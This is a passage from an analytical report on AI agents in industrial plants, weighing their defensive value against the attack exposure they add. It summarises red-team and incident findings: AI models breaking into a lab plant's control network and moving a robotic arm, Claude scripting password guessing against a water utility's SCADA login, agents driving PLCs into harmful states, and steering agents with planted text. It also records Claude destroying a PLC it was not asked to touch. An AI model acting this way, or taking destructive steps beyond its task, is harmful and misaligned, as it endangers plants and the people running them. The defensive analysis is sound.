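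Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that the SANS Institute recommends testing these plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant manually. Among organisations that test every year and include OT in their recovery plans, 46 percent expected to bring their most critical facility back within a day, compared with 27 percent of all respondents. These are the respondents' own estimates, and well-funded plants may be more likely both to prepare this way and to recover quickly.

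Knowledge of the plant may also depend on very few people. In the same survey, 68 percent said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

A plant that reaches a safe state may still have trouble starting again. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring* (2026), Shankar Somasundaram, who runs the security company Asimily, describes plants that had a backup of a controller but had lost the engineer who knew why it was set up that way, so nobody could confirm that the backup was still correct. He has seen some recoveries take a few days longer than planned and others months longer, and he warns that a plant may wait two weeks for the manufacturer's engineer.

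The tank's limits are part of the PLC's program, so the same problem applies to them. If the factory restores a backup from before the engineer added the limits, the heater will work normally, but the PLC will again accept a setpoint of 94 °C. The factory can check for this in advance by loading the backup onto the spare PLC that it uses to test new models and sending that PLC a setpoint of 95 °C.

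## The defensive view: AI agents that protect plants

The limits in a PLC protect the tank only while somebody keeps them up to date and tests the backups, and many plants are short of people who can do this. Supporters of defensive AI argue that it can help with this shortage by listing a plant's devices, picking out the patches that matter, and spotting and stopping intruders sooner than the staff could. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the SANS Institute's main 2026 survey, a third of organisations were deploying AI or automation to make up for missing staff. The most common investment was in detecting threats and anomalies in real time.

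### What the holders claim and sell

Many plants don't have a complete list of their connected devices. In a survey of 603 security and operations leaders by Honeywell, which sells building controls and industrial security products, only 21 percent had one. According to Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026), 42 percent of those with good lists recovered from their worst incident within six hours, against 25 percent of those with poor ones. The group with poor lists had only 91 members, and organisations that keep good lists may also do other things well that speed recovery.

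AI may also make it worthwhile to protect rare equipment. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint says a town may depend on a system with only a dozen copies in the world, for which nobody would normally develop a defence. He thinks AI agents can now write one (Alspach, 2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*).

Dragos claims that its patch ranking directs staff to the 3 to 6 percent of flaws that need immediate action. A plant with 500 known flaws would have 15 to 30 to deal with first, few enough for staff to test the patches before a maintenance stop. Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, hopes that AI will help defenders find flaws before attackers do, but expects developers' time and the cost of running AI to limit this.

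The strongest argument for defensive agents is speed. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory went from a compromised machine at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Organisations in the main SANS survey caught only 41 percent of their incidents within 24 hours, according to Help Net Security. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a laboratory lacks the night shifts and old equipment of a real plant, but waiting until morning to respond to an attack this fast would clearly be too late.

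Most of these people have something to sell. Dragos launched EmberAI in June 2026, an AI assistant that analysts can ask in plain language about their devices and the flaws in them, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Dragos AI assistant EmberAI targets the OT security skills gap* (2026). Nozomi Networks sells Compass, a platform for managing devices and their flaws, according to Help Net Security's *New infosec products of the week* (2026). Palo Alto Networks, which also sells security tools, found in its own survey that 91 percent of respondents expect AI tools to help against AI-powered attacks. Plant operators are more hesitant. Help Net Security reports that only 18 percent of respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats were very confident that their tools could handle an AI-enabled attack. Respondents named a lack of AI skills and doubts about trusting the technology as the main limits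 on using it for defence, so the skills shortage that AI is supposed to relieve also makes it harder to adopt.

### An agent that restarts machines

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes a defensive agent, built at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, that acts without human approval. The network it defends resembles the example factory's. Two water tanks each have a PLC, and three supervisory computers (two operator screens and an engineering workstation) can control both. An attacker starts in the office network and tries to reach the tanks.

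Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of data packets. One covers traffic between the parts of the network, three cover traffic between each supervisory computer and the office, and two cover traffic between each PLC and the supervisory computers. The agent has no access to the packets' contents or the water levels. It can do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything at once. A reset reboots the equipment and gives it new credentials and a new network address, which can interrupt a running process.

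Le and Stadler trained the agent to keep the total of these costs low:

| Situation or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a supervisory computer | 0.2 per 30 seconds |
| Attacker has broken into it | 1.5 per 30 seconds |
| Attacker has learned from it how to control the PLCs | 3.5 per 30 seconds |
| Attacker has tampered with a tank | 10 per 30 seconds |
| Resetting one supervisory computer | 2 |
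| Resetting one tank process | 3 |
| Resetting everything | 12 |

With these penalties, restarting a tank is worthwhile whenever the chance of tampering exceeds 30 percent, even if the restart prevents only 30 seconds of tampering. That may suit a water tank that restarts in a minute. A steam turbine can take hours to bring back, so a restart penalty of 3 would be far too low for it.

The researchers could not train the agent on a working plant, so they copied the network in software and attacked the copy for 14 days, collecting 40,000 sets of packet counts. Learning how the counts vary with every combination of network state and defensive action would have required about 100 million sets, or roughly a century of recording, so they learned only how the counts vary with the attacker's current action. The agent then trained in a faster simulation, which took about an hour on a laptop processor.

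The best version keeps 500 possible states of the network and updates them with each new set of counts. From these it estimates how likely it is that the attacker has reached each stage on each machine. Le and Stadler tested it on the software copy, with 20 runs of 50 minutes against each of three attackers: one that took the shortest route to the tanks, one that explored first, and one that avoided recently reset machines. It did better than two versions that used only recent packet counts, and came close to an agent with full knowledge of the attack. In simulation it also beat a simple rule that reset equipment once the expected damage passed a threshold. The paper shows these results in charts, without exact figures.

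The comparison with full knowledge makes the agent look somewhat better than it would in practice. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the 500 states are updated with a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender would not have. Every test run also included an attacker, so the results don't show how often the agent would restart a healthy plant. Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work.

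They did not test other network layouts either. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained agents that can handle a changing number of machines without retraining. That would help in plants, which add and remove machines. On a virtual network with simulated users, these agents defended better overall than a hand-written policy and came closest to human operators. Changing a PLC's address could also cause problems in practice. The KTH copy passed each new address on automatically, but a plant with addresses written into its programs could lose contact with the PLC after a reset.

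### A language model with a forecaster as its check

Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, let a language model propose changes to the process itself, and tested each proposal on a forecast before accepting it. They used recorded data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), an experimental treatment plant for security research, and concentrated on the level of one tank. A level above 1,000 millimetres counted as a breach. The system works as follows:

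1. TimesFM, Google's general-purpose model for forecasting series of numbers, takes the last 720 readings and predicts the next 24.
2. If any predicted level is above the limit, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration.
3. The software discards any proposal that would add water or exceed the permitted rate or duration.
4. It subtracts the drained water from the forecast. At 50 millimetres a step, the predicted level falls by 50 after one step and 100 after two.
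5. It chooses the proposal with the lowest predicted peak, or does nothing if none improves on the original forecast.

A complete decision took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, which is fast enough for a tank. The researchers ran 15 trials with artificial disturbances in the readings, then repeated them with TimesFM replaced by two other kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a TCN.

| Forecaster | Trials with a predicted breach | Predicted breaches prevented | Share of all 15 trials |
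|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 | 33 percent |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 | 27 percent |
| TCN | 6 | 2 | 13 percent |

Gopali and colleagues conclude from the last column that their system performed best, but the comparison is weak. Each forecaster's own predictions determined both whether a breach was coming and whether the drain had prevented it. A forecaster that predicts higher levels therefore has more predicted breaches to prevent, and the LSTM was credited with preventing every breach it predicted. The drain was not run in a plant or a simulator, so nobody knows which forecasts were right. The paper's text also counts four prevented breaches among the five sudden spikes, but its results list three.

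The check seems a good idea. Gopali and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposed filling a tank that was about to overflow, and that the system never accepted such a proposal. But they don't report how many of the 16 rejected proposals were dangerous rather than merely worse than the one chosen.

A more serious problem is that the system treats its sensor readings as accurate. Ten of the 15 trials imitated faulty sensors, with readings that drifted or became noisy. If the sensor is wrong, the tank is not overflowing and should not be drained. The system chose to drain it in three of these ten trials, and the study counted two of the three as successes. An attacker who forged a high level reading could get the same response.

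### Why most alarms are false

A defensive agent that acts on its own will sometimes act on a false alarm. As with the anomaly detector that checked the tank every hour, most of its alarms will be false if real attacks are rare. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the general case in 2000 for office computers. The share of alarms that are genuine is

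*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the chance that an attack is under way during a given check, *d* is the chance that the detector notices it, and *f* is the chance of an alarm when nothing is wrong.

Suppose a detector checks the factory once an hour, detects 90 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. It makes 26,280 checks in three years. In the main SANS survey, 34 percent of organisations had an incident within a year, so one attack in three years is a reasonable guess. If the attack lasts an hour, *p* is 1 in 26,280. Over three years the detector produces 0.9 genuine alarms on average and about 26 false ones, so only about 3 percent of its alarms are genuine.

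Now suppose that each alarm makes the agent stop a production line that takes four hours to restart. The false alarms would stop production for 105 hours in three years. In Honeywell's survey, the worst incidents averaged 16.2 hours of downtime. Even if the agent prevented all of this downtime whenever it noticed an attack, it would save less than 15 hours. The agent would be worth having only if attacks were much worse, like the one that stopped the Petro Rabigh refinery for ten days.

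Even one false alarm in 1,000 checks is hard to achieve. *SRLR* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.68 percent for its detector of attacks on PLCs, which would give the factory about 179 false alarms in three years. *Sherlock* (2025) tested detectors on a simulated power grid. One caught 15 of 18 attacks but raised 94 false alarms, while two others raised one false alarm each and caught no attacks. Checking more often leads to more errors. An agent that decides every 30 seconds and makes one error in 1,000 decisions would make almost three errors a day.

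Results from simulators may also be too optimistic. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors, all set to one false alarm in 1,000. On a simulated chemical process, the older statistical methods caught six of seven kinds of disturbance every time. On data from a real sodium test facility, detection rates fell by different amounts, and neural networks did worst.

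A person could check each alarm before anyone stops the line, but operators may stop trusting the alarms. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants which suggest that most operators no longer trust a device by the time half its alarms are false. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) concluded that false alarms were still a problem and that researchers still had no clear idea what false-alarm rate would be low enough.

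### A defender with write access

The main objection to the defensive view is that an agent with enough access to stop an attack can also shut down the plant. The KTH agent needs administrator rights on every supervisory computer and both PLCs because it changes their credentials. The tank's energy-saving agent, by contrast, can only set one temperature. Anyone who took over the defensive agent could shut down both tanks and lock out the staff.

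The defensive agent also has the same weaknesses as any other agent. Its model becomes less accurate as the plant changes, and its supplier can send a bad update, as CrowdStrike did. If it is a language model that reads logs, it is vulnerable to prompt injection. If it reacts to unusual traffic, an intruder may be able to make it restart a tank just by generating such traffic, without taking over the agent.

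Supporters of this view reply that the agent does not need so much authority. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes an agent that adjusts monitoring, access and network barriers but does not command the process. Safety limits, operator approval and the ability to undo each change constrain it further. Dragos limits its EmberAI assistant to giving advice. According to Control Global's *Dragos debuts OT-native AI built on real-world expertise*, it runs inside the customer's own installation, and the person responsible for the plant makes the final decision.

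At the example factory, the choice of authority would have these consequences:

| What the defensive agent may do | Effect of a false alarm | What an intruder who controls the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise staff | Wastes a few minutes | Hide an attack or send staff to the wrong place |
| Cut off the energy-saving agent's computer | Tank returns to 80 °C | Waste some energy |
| Cut off the engineering workstation | Delays program changes | Keep engineers from repairing a PLC |
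| Cut off the SCADA server | Operators lose sight of the tank, while the PLC keeps heating it | Leave operators without a view during an attack |
| Restart the PLC | Heater is off for a few minutes | Restart it repeatedly until the batch spoils |

An agent that only advises is the safest option, but it gives up much of the speed. If an attacker needs 16 minutes to reach the control network, someone has to read the alert, believe it and act within that time, at any hour. Palo Alto Networks' survey found that 15 percent of organisations contain incidents within minutes through automation, up from 10 percent a year earlier (Help Net Security, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026).

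A sensible compromise for the factory is to let the agent act on its own only to cut the link between the office and the plant, and have it advise on everything else. This would block the route that Booz Allen's models took. A false alarm would do little harm, because the PLC and SCADA server don't need the office to heat the tank. At 26 false alarms in three years, the factory would lose the link about once every six weeks. The staff should be able to restore it with a switch beside the firewall that the agent cannot override, since an intruder might trigger the cut-off to keep outside help from connecting.

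## Which weaknesses attackers have used

A switch that cuts the plant's link to the office network helps only against attackers who come in through that network. The inheritance and added-risk views first disagree about whether attackers need anything new to harm a plant that uses an AI agent.

Attackers can use an AI model as a tool or attack the AI agent that a plant runs. Almost all the evidence so far is about AI as a tool. It still bears on the dispute, because an attacker with a fast and capable tool can choose among many weaknesses, and the ones they choose show which are easiest to use.

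### An attempt on a water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. One victim was the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. The security firm Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos to help with the utility's case. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them AI-written attack scripts.

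The attacker used two commercial AI services. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and refined the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish. In January the attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to gather information about it. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had set out to reach control systems.

Within hours, Claude found a server that connects the office to the control systems and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Nobody had given it any background on industrial systems, but it identified the server as a valuable target and noticed that the login page required a single password. It then compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically.

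None of them worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The summary does not describe what lay between the login page and the pumps, so it is unclear how close the attacker came to causing damage.

Guessing faster does little to help an attacker against a good password. A tool that tries 10,000 likely passwords will open any device that still has its default password, but its chance of guessing twelve random lower-case letters is about one in ten trillion. A tool a thousand times faster would have a chance of about one in ten billion in the same time.

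Claude mainly reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed. It wrote a 17,000-line attack program with 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques, and turned another tool from basic to professional within two days. Dragos concluded that current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but make those systems more visible to intruders who are already in the office network. Dragos also said it does not see attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

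Dragos, which sells network monitoring for plants, may be right that strategies based only on prevention will become less effective, but prevention worked in this case.

The case also suggests how an attacker might find an AI agent. The agent's computer at the example factory handles office data and can send setpoints to the tank, so it resembles the server that Claude picked out. An attacker's AI tool would probably pick it out for the same reasons, even if the attacker did not know about the tank.

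### Warnings from US agencies

On 19 August 2026, several US agencies published a joint warning about attacks on Siemens controllers (NSA, 2026). NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who use AI-written scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring software. They look for controllers that are reachable from the internet or poorly separated from other networks, and get in through known flaws and default or weak logins. They mainly target ordinary and safety controllers in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

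The agencies consider the use of AI a real change because it greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write a working attack. The attackers read data from controllers to learn how each plant works, and they test their tools on particular controller models. The agencies believe this is preparation for disrupting plants at a time the attackers choose.

The advisory reports no physical damage and does not give the number of affected plants or explain how the agencies recognised the scripts as AI-written. TechInformed points out that the advisory names no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) calls a link to suspected Iranian attacks on US water systems likely, but the agencies did not make that connection.

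One part of the agencies' advice is harder to follow in a plant with an AI agent. They tell defenders to look for controller traffic at odd hours, patterns that look automated rather than human, and changes without a work order. The tank's agent lowers the setpoint at night, automatically and without a work order, so it produces all three signs every day. If defenders excluded its computer from the alarms, they would also miss an intruder on that computer. A better rule would allow the computer to send one setpoint within the normal range and raise an alarm for anything else it sends.

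On 30 November CISA published a broader alert about agentic offensive frameworks, tools that use language-model agents to automate stages of an attack. State-sponsored groups and extortion gangs both use them, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). CISA wrote in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that these tools let attackers work faster, against more organisations and along more routes, without changing their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The agency therefore recommends familiar defences: fewer internet-facing systems, prompt patching, phishing-resistant login methods, minimal permissions and segmentation.

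CISA said in an alert that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk noted that CISA gave no total, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). CISA also did not say in the alert whether any of the attackers reached control systems, and a water company that lost only its customer records would still count as a critical infrastructure organisation.

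This is the clearest official support for the inheritance view. But speed and scale can change which old weaknesses are worth an attacker's time. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, told Help Net Security that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else mostly faced automated scans. AI agents make it easy to study a target closely, so an unusual or little-known system is no longer safe just because nobody bothers to study it.

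Roth's argument applies to AI agents in plants too. Installers often write custom software for each site to connect an agent to a particular PLC. A skilled attacker might never have spent a week studying that software at a small factory, but a tool that costs a few dollars an hour could. If the tool finds a shared password or a missing check, the weakness is an old kind in software that exists only because of the agent.

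Defenders also need to act quickly after a break-in. Roth observed that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. John Harmon of the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that, in his company's research, attackers used stolen logins an average of eight minutes after infection. CISA therefore advises organisations to decide in advance who may carry out approved and tested containment measures. At the factory, this could mean letting the night shift cut the office link without calling a manager first.

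For now the tools favour speed over stealth, so Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to connect to decoys. A factory could install a fake PLC that no legitimate machine has any reason to contact. Alarms from it would rarely be false, unlike those from the detectors in the previous section, as long as the agent's own software doesn't search the network for devices.

None of the most damaging attacks on plants in 2026 has a public link to AI. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that over six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and stopped a gas-turbine plant in Britain for four days. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes one series of attacks on US water systems in which the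 attackers changed the network addresses of internet-exposed controllers and set passwords on them. Several companies could no longer monitor their equipment, and some of it shut down. The attackers may have used AI without leaving evidence, but the attacks did not require it.

### From the edge of the network to the machines

Laboratory tests can show how far AI models get when nobody stops them early. Booz Allen built a mock manufacturing plant in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. It arranged the equipment in layered zones, as in a working factory. It told the AI models where the network boundaries were but gave them no code, engineering documents or industrial guidance.

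The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen set. They mapped the network, matched equipment to known weaknesses, wrote working exploits and got into the production systems. In the last test, they found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. The break-in time of just over 16 minutes comes from a single run.

The models mostly relied on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords, as a skilled engineer attacking them might have. Help Net Security describes speed as the main change, because one run combined work that used to require several specialists and take days.

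Firewalls, segmentation and security software on the computers slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller did not accept a stop command at first, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. The models often got past these obstacles by switching methods or finding another route. The evidence for containment is therefore weaker than if the defences had blocked them completely, but any delay is useful if somebody is watching the alarms.

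In the SCADA test, a model's first attempt to change the operators' screens had no effect. The model found out why, tried again and filled the control-room display with its own image. It had also found that one SCADA server held open connections to fourteen devices in two process areas, including every PLC it had identified. From that server, it could have sent real commands to the PLCs while showing the operators false values.

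That server had much the same reach as the example agent's computer would have if that computer connected directly to all twelve zones of a site instead of using a broker.

The rules of the test required the models to wait for a person's approval before anything physical happened. This sensible precaution means the test cannot show how often the models would have sent a harmful or useless command by mistake. The account also omits the number of runs and the times for the others, and gives no sign that defenders tried to remove the models. It lists no AI agent among the plant's equipment, so the models met every objective at a plant with only inherited exposure.

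### From a controller to lasting damage

Reaching a controller does not guarantee physical damage, as the earlier example of a forged setpoint showed. Zhou and colleagues measured how often AI agents that reached a controller went on to cause such damage. They combined four commercial PLCs with four simulated processes and tested five families of language models on each combination, for 240 runs in total.

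Each agent started with network access to a PLC, a description of the process and a harmful goal. It could see some live information about the process, but it had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which stored values mattered. A run succeeded only if the harmful condition lasted for a set time. The researchers scored runs from separate recordings of the network, the PLC and the process, so an agent could not earn credit just by claiming success.

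| How far the run got | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid data read from the PLC | 98 | 40.8 percent |
| Data read, but no change to a value that affects the process | 5 | 2.1 percent |
| Relevant value changed, but the full effect did not last | 62 | 25.8 percent |
| Lasting physical effect | 75 | 31.3 percent |

The most common obstacle was getting the PLC to respond. This gives a plant only limited protection, because at least one of the 15 runs succeeded for each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process.

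The second obstacle was keeping the process in a harmful state. Of the 137 agents that changed a relevant value, 75 (55 percent) succeeded. The success rate among these agents was 44.2 percent with a poorer view of the process and 64.0 percent with a richer one. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an association, but the tank example shows why a richer view would help. An attacker who sends a setpoint of 60 and learns only that the PLC accepted it cannot tell whether the liquid is cooling. If the display also shows the temperature and heater power, the attacker can see within minutes whether the command worked and try something else if it did not.

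The computer that runs an AI agent collects this information. The tank's agent has the temperature, the heater power, a forecast and a record of how the tank responded to past setpoints. An intruder who copies this data could attack the PLC more effectively without touching the model. For the tank, the historian and SCADA server already hold most of these readings, as a supporter of the inheritance view would point out. But where an agent gathers data from twelve zones that nobody had combined before, an intruder on its computer could see all of it in one place.

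It is hard to know whether 31.3 percent is too high or too low for a real plant. The agents did not have to break into the network, and simplified models replaced the physical processes. The figure also does not measure how often an operator or a separate safety system would have stepped in. On the other hand, the agents had only about half an hour per run on average, and they had to follow rules that real attackers would not, which barred them from changing the controller's management settings or running a program that keeps sending commands.

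### When the controller has a flaw to exploit

The AI models in these tests mostly used the controllers' intended functions. Forescout, which sells security products for connected devices, tried the harder task of exploiting a software flaw with Claude's help. Its researchers had already used a known flaw to run their own code on one PLC model and wanted to do the same on a similar model. They gave Claude the working exploit, a copy of the second PLC's built-in software and access to the PLC itself.

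Claude succeeded only with a lot of help. It spent much of its time on wrong explanations and irrelevant code, and several sessions filled the model's working memory before it found the problem. The researchers switched to a more capable version of Claude, steered it away from dead ends and helped it analyse the PLC's software. The final stage cost $535.74 in model fees and took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days.

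ITPro reported that the whole exploit took that time and money. This understates the effort, because neither figure includes the earlier sessions and the $535.74 also excludes the researchers' pay. Forescout acknowledges that one could argue the same researcher would have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI.

Once the first attack worked, Claude wrote two more harmless demonstration programs within 12 minutes. The researchers then asked it to develop them into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely. While the model was following its instructions, one of its test programs wrote to permanent memory and destroyed the PLC, which nobody had asked for.

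Destroying a controller is a failure for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but it would have been a success for attackers who want destruction, like those in Poland. An AI agent could also make such an error without an attacker, for example if a factory lets it help engineers repair a PLC program and gives it direct access to the running controller. Forescout considers an authorised agent taking the wrong action a more immediate risk than an agent deciding to attack. The factory can avoid most of this risk by keeping the agent's work on a spare PLC.

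The test covered one exploit on one controller, with no industrial process attached and no comparison group working without AI. It gives a rough idea of why attackers prefer default passwords, which are free and need no expert. Forescout agrees that attacks like its own are less attractive than easier alternatives for now, but expects them to require less money and expertise as models improve.

### What plants report

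Surveys cover more plants than incident reports do, but in less depth. The SANS Institute's 2026 survey on AI threats to industrial systems asked how attackers get in. Help Net Security gives these figures for the three routes that grew:

| Entry route | Respondents who named it in 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices reachable from the internet | 33 percent | 44 percent |
| Compromise of a supplier | 21 percent | 30 percent |
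| Removable media | 15 percent | 24 percent |

The SANS Institute concluded that the entry points were largely the same as the year before, and that attacks had become faster, more numerous and harder to notice. This fits CISA's alert, except that the tools described there favour speed over stealth. The two sources may differ because they cover different attackers. In the SANS survey, 58 percent of respondents said they had seen malware in plants that adapts to avoid detection, but a respondent's impression of malware is much less reliable than an investigation.

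Help Net Security doesn't report how many people answered this survey. The 330 respondents to the SANS Institute's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025) and the respondents to its main 2026 survey answered different questionnaires. OPSWAT, which sponsored the survey (GovEvents, *OPSWAT*), sells products that check removable media, so the rise in that row suits its business. The figure may still be right, but a nine-point change between two samples calls for caution.

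Respondents' budget priorities also seem to conflict with the attacks they report. Security for removable media and other portable devices fell from fourth to seventh place, although attacks through these devices grew.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how many plants have an agent with write access. Of the organisations surveyed, 37 percent had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, optimisation or process control. Of the deployments already in operation, 26 percent could write to control systems, and the owners of another 26 percent were unsure whether theirs could.

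The survey figures suggest that AI could write to control systems at no more than about one in ten organisations (26 percent of the 37 percent). The true share is probably lower because some of the 37 percent were only running pilots. If every unsure respondent had such AI, the upper limit would be about one in five. These estimates also rest on a small part of the sample. If 300 people answered and half of the 37 percent were past the pilot stage, the 26 percent would represent about 14 deployments, and its true value could easily be between 15 and 38 percent.

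Even this may overstate how many plants have an agent worth attacking. An AI system that writes a maintenance forecast to an operator's display counts as writing data, but an attacker who controls it can do little more than mislead the operator. An agent that sets a tank's temperature or a distillation column's valves is a much better target.

### What the lack of attacks on agents shows

The incidents and tests support the inheritance view on one point. Attackers who reach plants today mostly use exposed devices, weak passwords and known flaws, and AI helps them find and use these faster. An attacker who can send the tank's PLC a setpoint of 60 directly has no reason to write a maintenance note that might persuade the agent to send it.

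None of these incidents involved an attack on an AI agent, but this does not show that attackers are uninterested in agents, because there would be few such attacks even if they were interested. Suppose investigators publish thorough reports on 30 attacks on plants in a year, one plant in ten has an AI agent with write access, and attackers who come across such an agent attack it one time in five. Each report then has a 2 percent chance of describing an attack on an agent, and the chance that none of the 30 does is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. If investigators recognise only half of the attacks on agents, the chance that no report describes one rises to 74 percent.

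A year without such a report is therefore only weak evidence that attackers avoid agents. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that attackers target agents one time in five and that they never do would still give the first possibility a 35 percent chance after that year, or 43 percent if investigators miss half the cases. If half of all plants had such agents and attackers targeted them one time in five, the chance of no reports would be about 4 percent, provided investigators recognised every case. A year without reports would then be good evidence that attackers prefer other routes.

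Investigators may well miss half the cases or more. Dispel, which sells secure remote access, reports in *SANS State of ICS/OT Security 2025* that the 2025 survey found visibility drops sharply at Levels 2 and 3 of the plant and at remote sites. The tank's agent and the SCADA server that carries its commands are at Levels 2 and 3. Staff could also mistake an attack on the agent, such as the planted note, for a model error.

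Attackers have already compromised LiteLLM and similar packages used to build agents, but nobody has shown that they used this software to change a physical process.

A thorough investigation of an incident at a plant that runs an agent with write access would be much better evidence than another year without reported incidents. If the logs showed that the intruder had reached the agent's computer, ignored the model and used a default password on the PLC, that would directly support the inheritance view. If they showed a changed setpoint that no operator, fault or ordinary model error could explain, that would support the added-risk view.

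## One plant compared with and without an agent

Attackers' choices so far are weak evidence of how much exposure an agent adds to a plant. One way to estimate the added exposure is to count the routes by which an outsider could change a setpoint in the same plant, first without the agent and then with it.

Take the example tank. Without an agent, an outsider can come in through the business network, on removable media or through a controller exposed to the internet. The agent adds three more routes. Somebody can take over its cloud or supplier account, steer it with false numbers or planted text, or get a tampered component onto its computer. If each route has a yearly chance *p* of succeeding and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

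1 − Π(1 − *p*)

Each (1 − *p*) is the chance that one route fails, and Π multiplies these chances across all the routes. The table's values of *p* are made up because nobody has measured them.

| Route to a changed setpoint | Weak plant | Well-defended plant |
|---|---|---|
| Business network | 3 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Removable media | 2 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Exposed controller | 1 percent | 0.5 percent |
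| Total without an agent | 5.9 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Agent's cloud or supplier account | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Steering through data | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Tampered component on the agent's computer | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Total with an agent that has write access | 8.2 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Total with a read-only agent | 6.4 percent | 2.0 percent |

Without the agent, the weak plant's setpoint has a 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.941 probability of staying unchanged, which leaves a 5.9 percent chance that it is changed. Adding the agent's three routes multiplies 0.941 by 0.975 and raises that chance to 8.2 percent.

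There is some evidence for giving the business network the largest chance in the weak plant. According to a report by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, cited in Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026), more than 70 percent of attacks on OT start in office IT. That supports the order of the routes but not the 3 percent figure.

The totals are just as hard to check. In the SANS Institute's main 2026 survey, 34 percent of organisations had an incident within a year, and Help Net Security reports that 72 percent of the incidents caused downtime. The security vendor Waterfall counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Many plants probably stop because of ransomware without anyone changing a setpoint, and many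 never make an incident public, so neither figure gives the probability needed for the table.

### The same agent in two plants

The agent adds about the same risk to each plant, 2.3 percentage points in the weak one and 2.4 in the well-defended one. This raises the weak plant's risk by about 40 percent and makes the well-defended plant's risk 2.6 times as high. The agent could therefore reasonably seem a side issue to someone who has mostly seen plants like the Polish wind farms, with their default logins, and the main issue to someone whose plant fixed those problems years ago.

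The difference affects what a plant should do first. If the weak plant keeps the agent and halves the chance on each of its three old routes, its total falls from 8.2 to 5.4 percent, a larger drop than it would get by removing the agent. The well-defended plant would lower its total by only 0.7 points by halving the chance on each old route, compared with 2.4 points by removing the agent.

A well-defended plant would probably protect its agent better too, so giving both plants the same added chances seems unfair. If the well-defended plant halves those chances, its total risk is 2.7 percent, still almost twice the 1.5 percent it had without an agent. If the agent's routes are a tenth as likely as the table assumes, the total is 1.7 percent. The agent roughly doubles the risk only where its routes combined are about as likely as all the old ones combined, and nobody knows how many plants are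 in that position.

Giving the agent read-only access removes two of the three added routes. A stolen supplier account or a planted note can then produce a misleading report, but it cannot send a setpoint. The tampered component is still a route because it puts malware on a machine inside the plant, and an intruder can try to reach other machines from there. Running the agent outside the control zones and sending it readings through a data diode closes this route too. The totals also exclude cases where an operator reads a false report and enters a bad setpoint. Owners who do not know whether their AI can write to the controls cannot tell which total applies to them.

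### Routes that depend on each other

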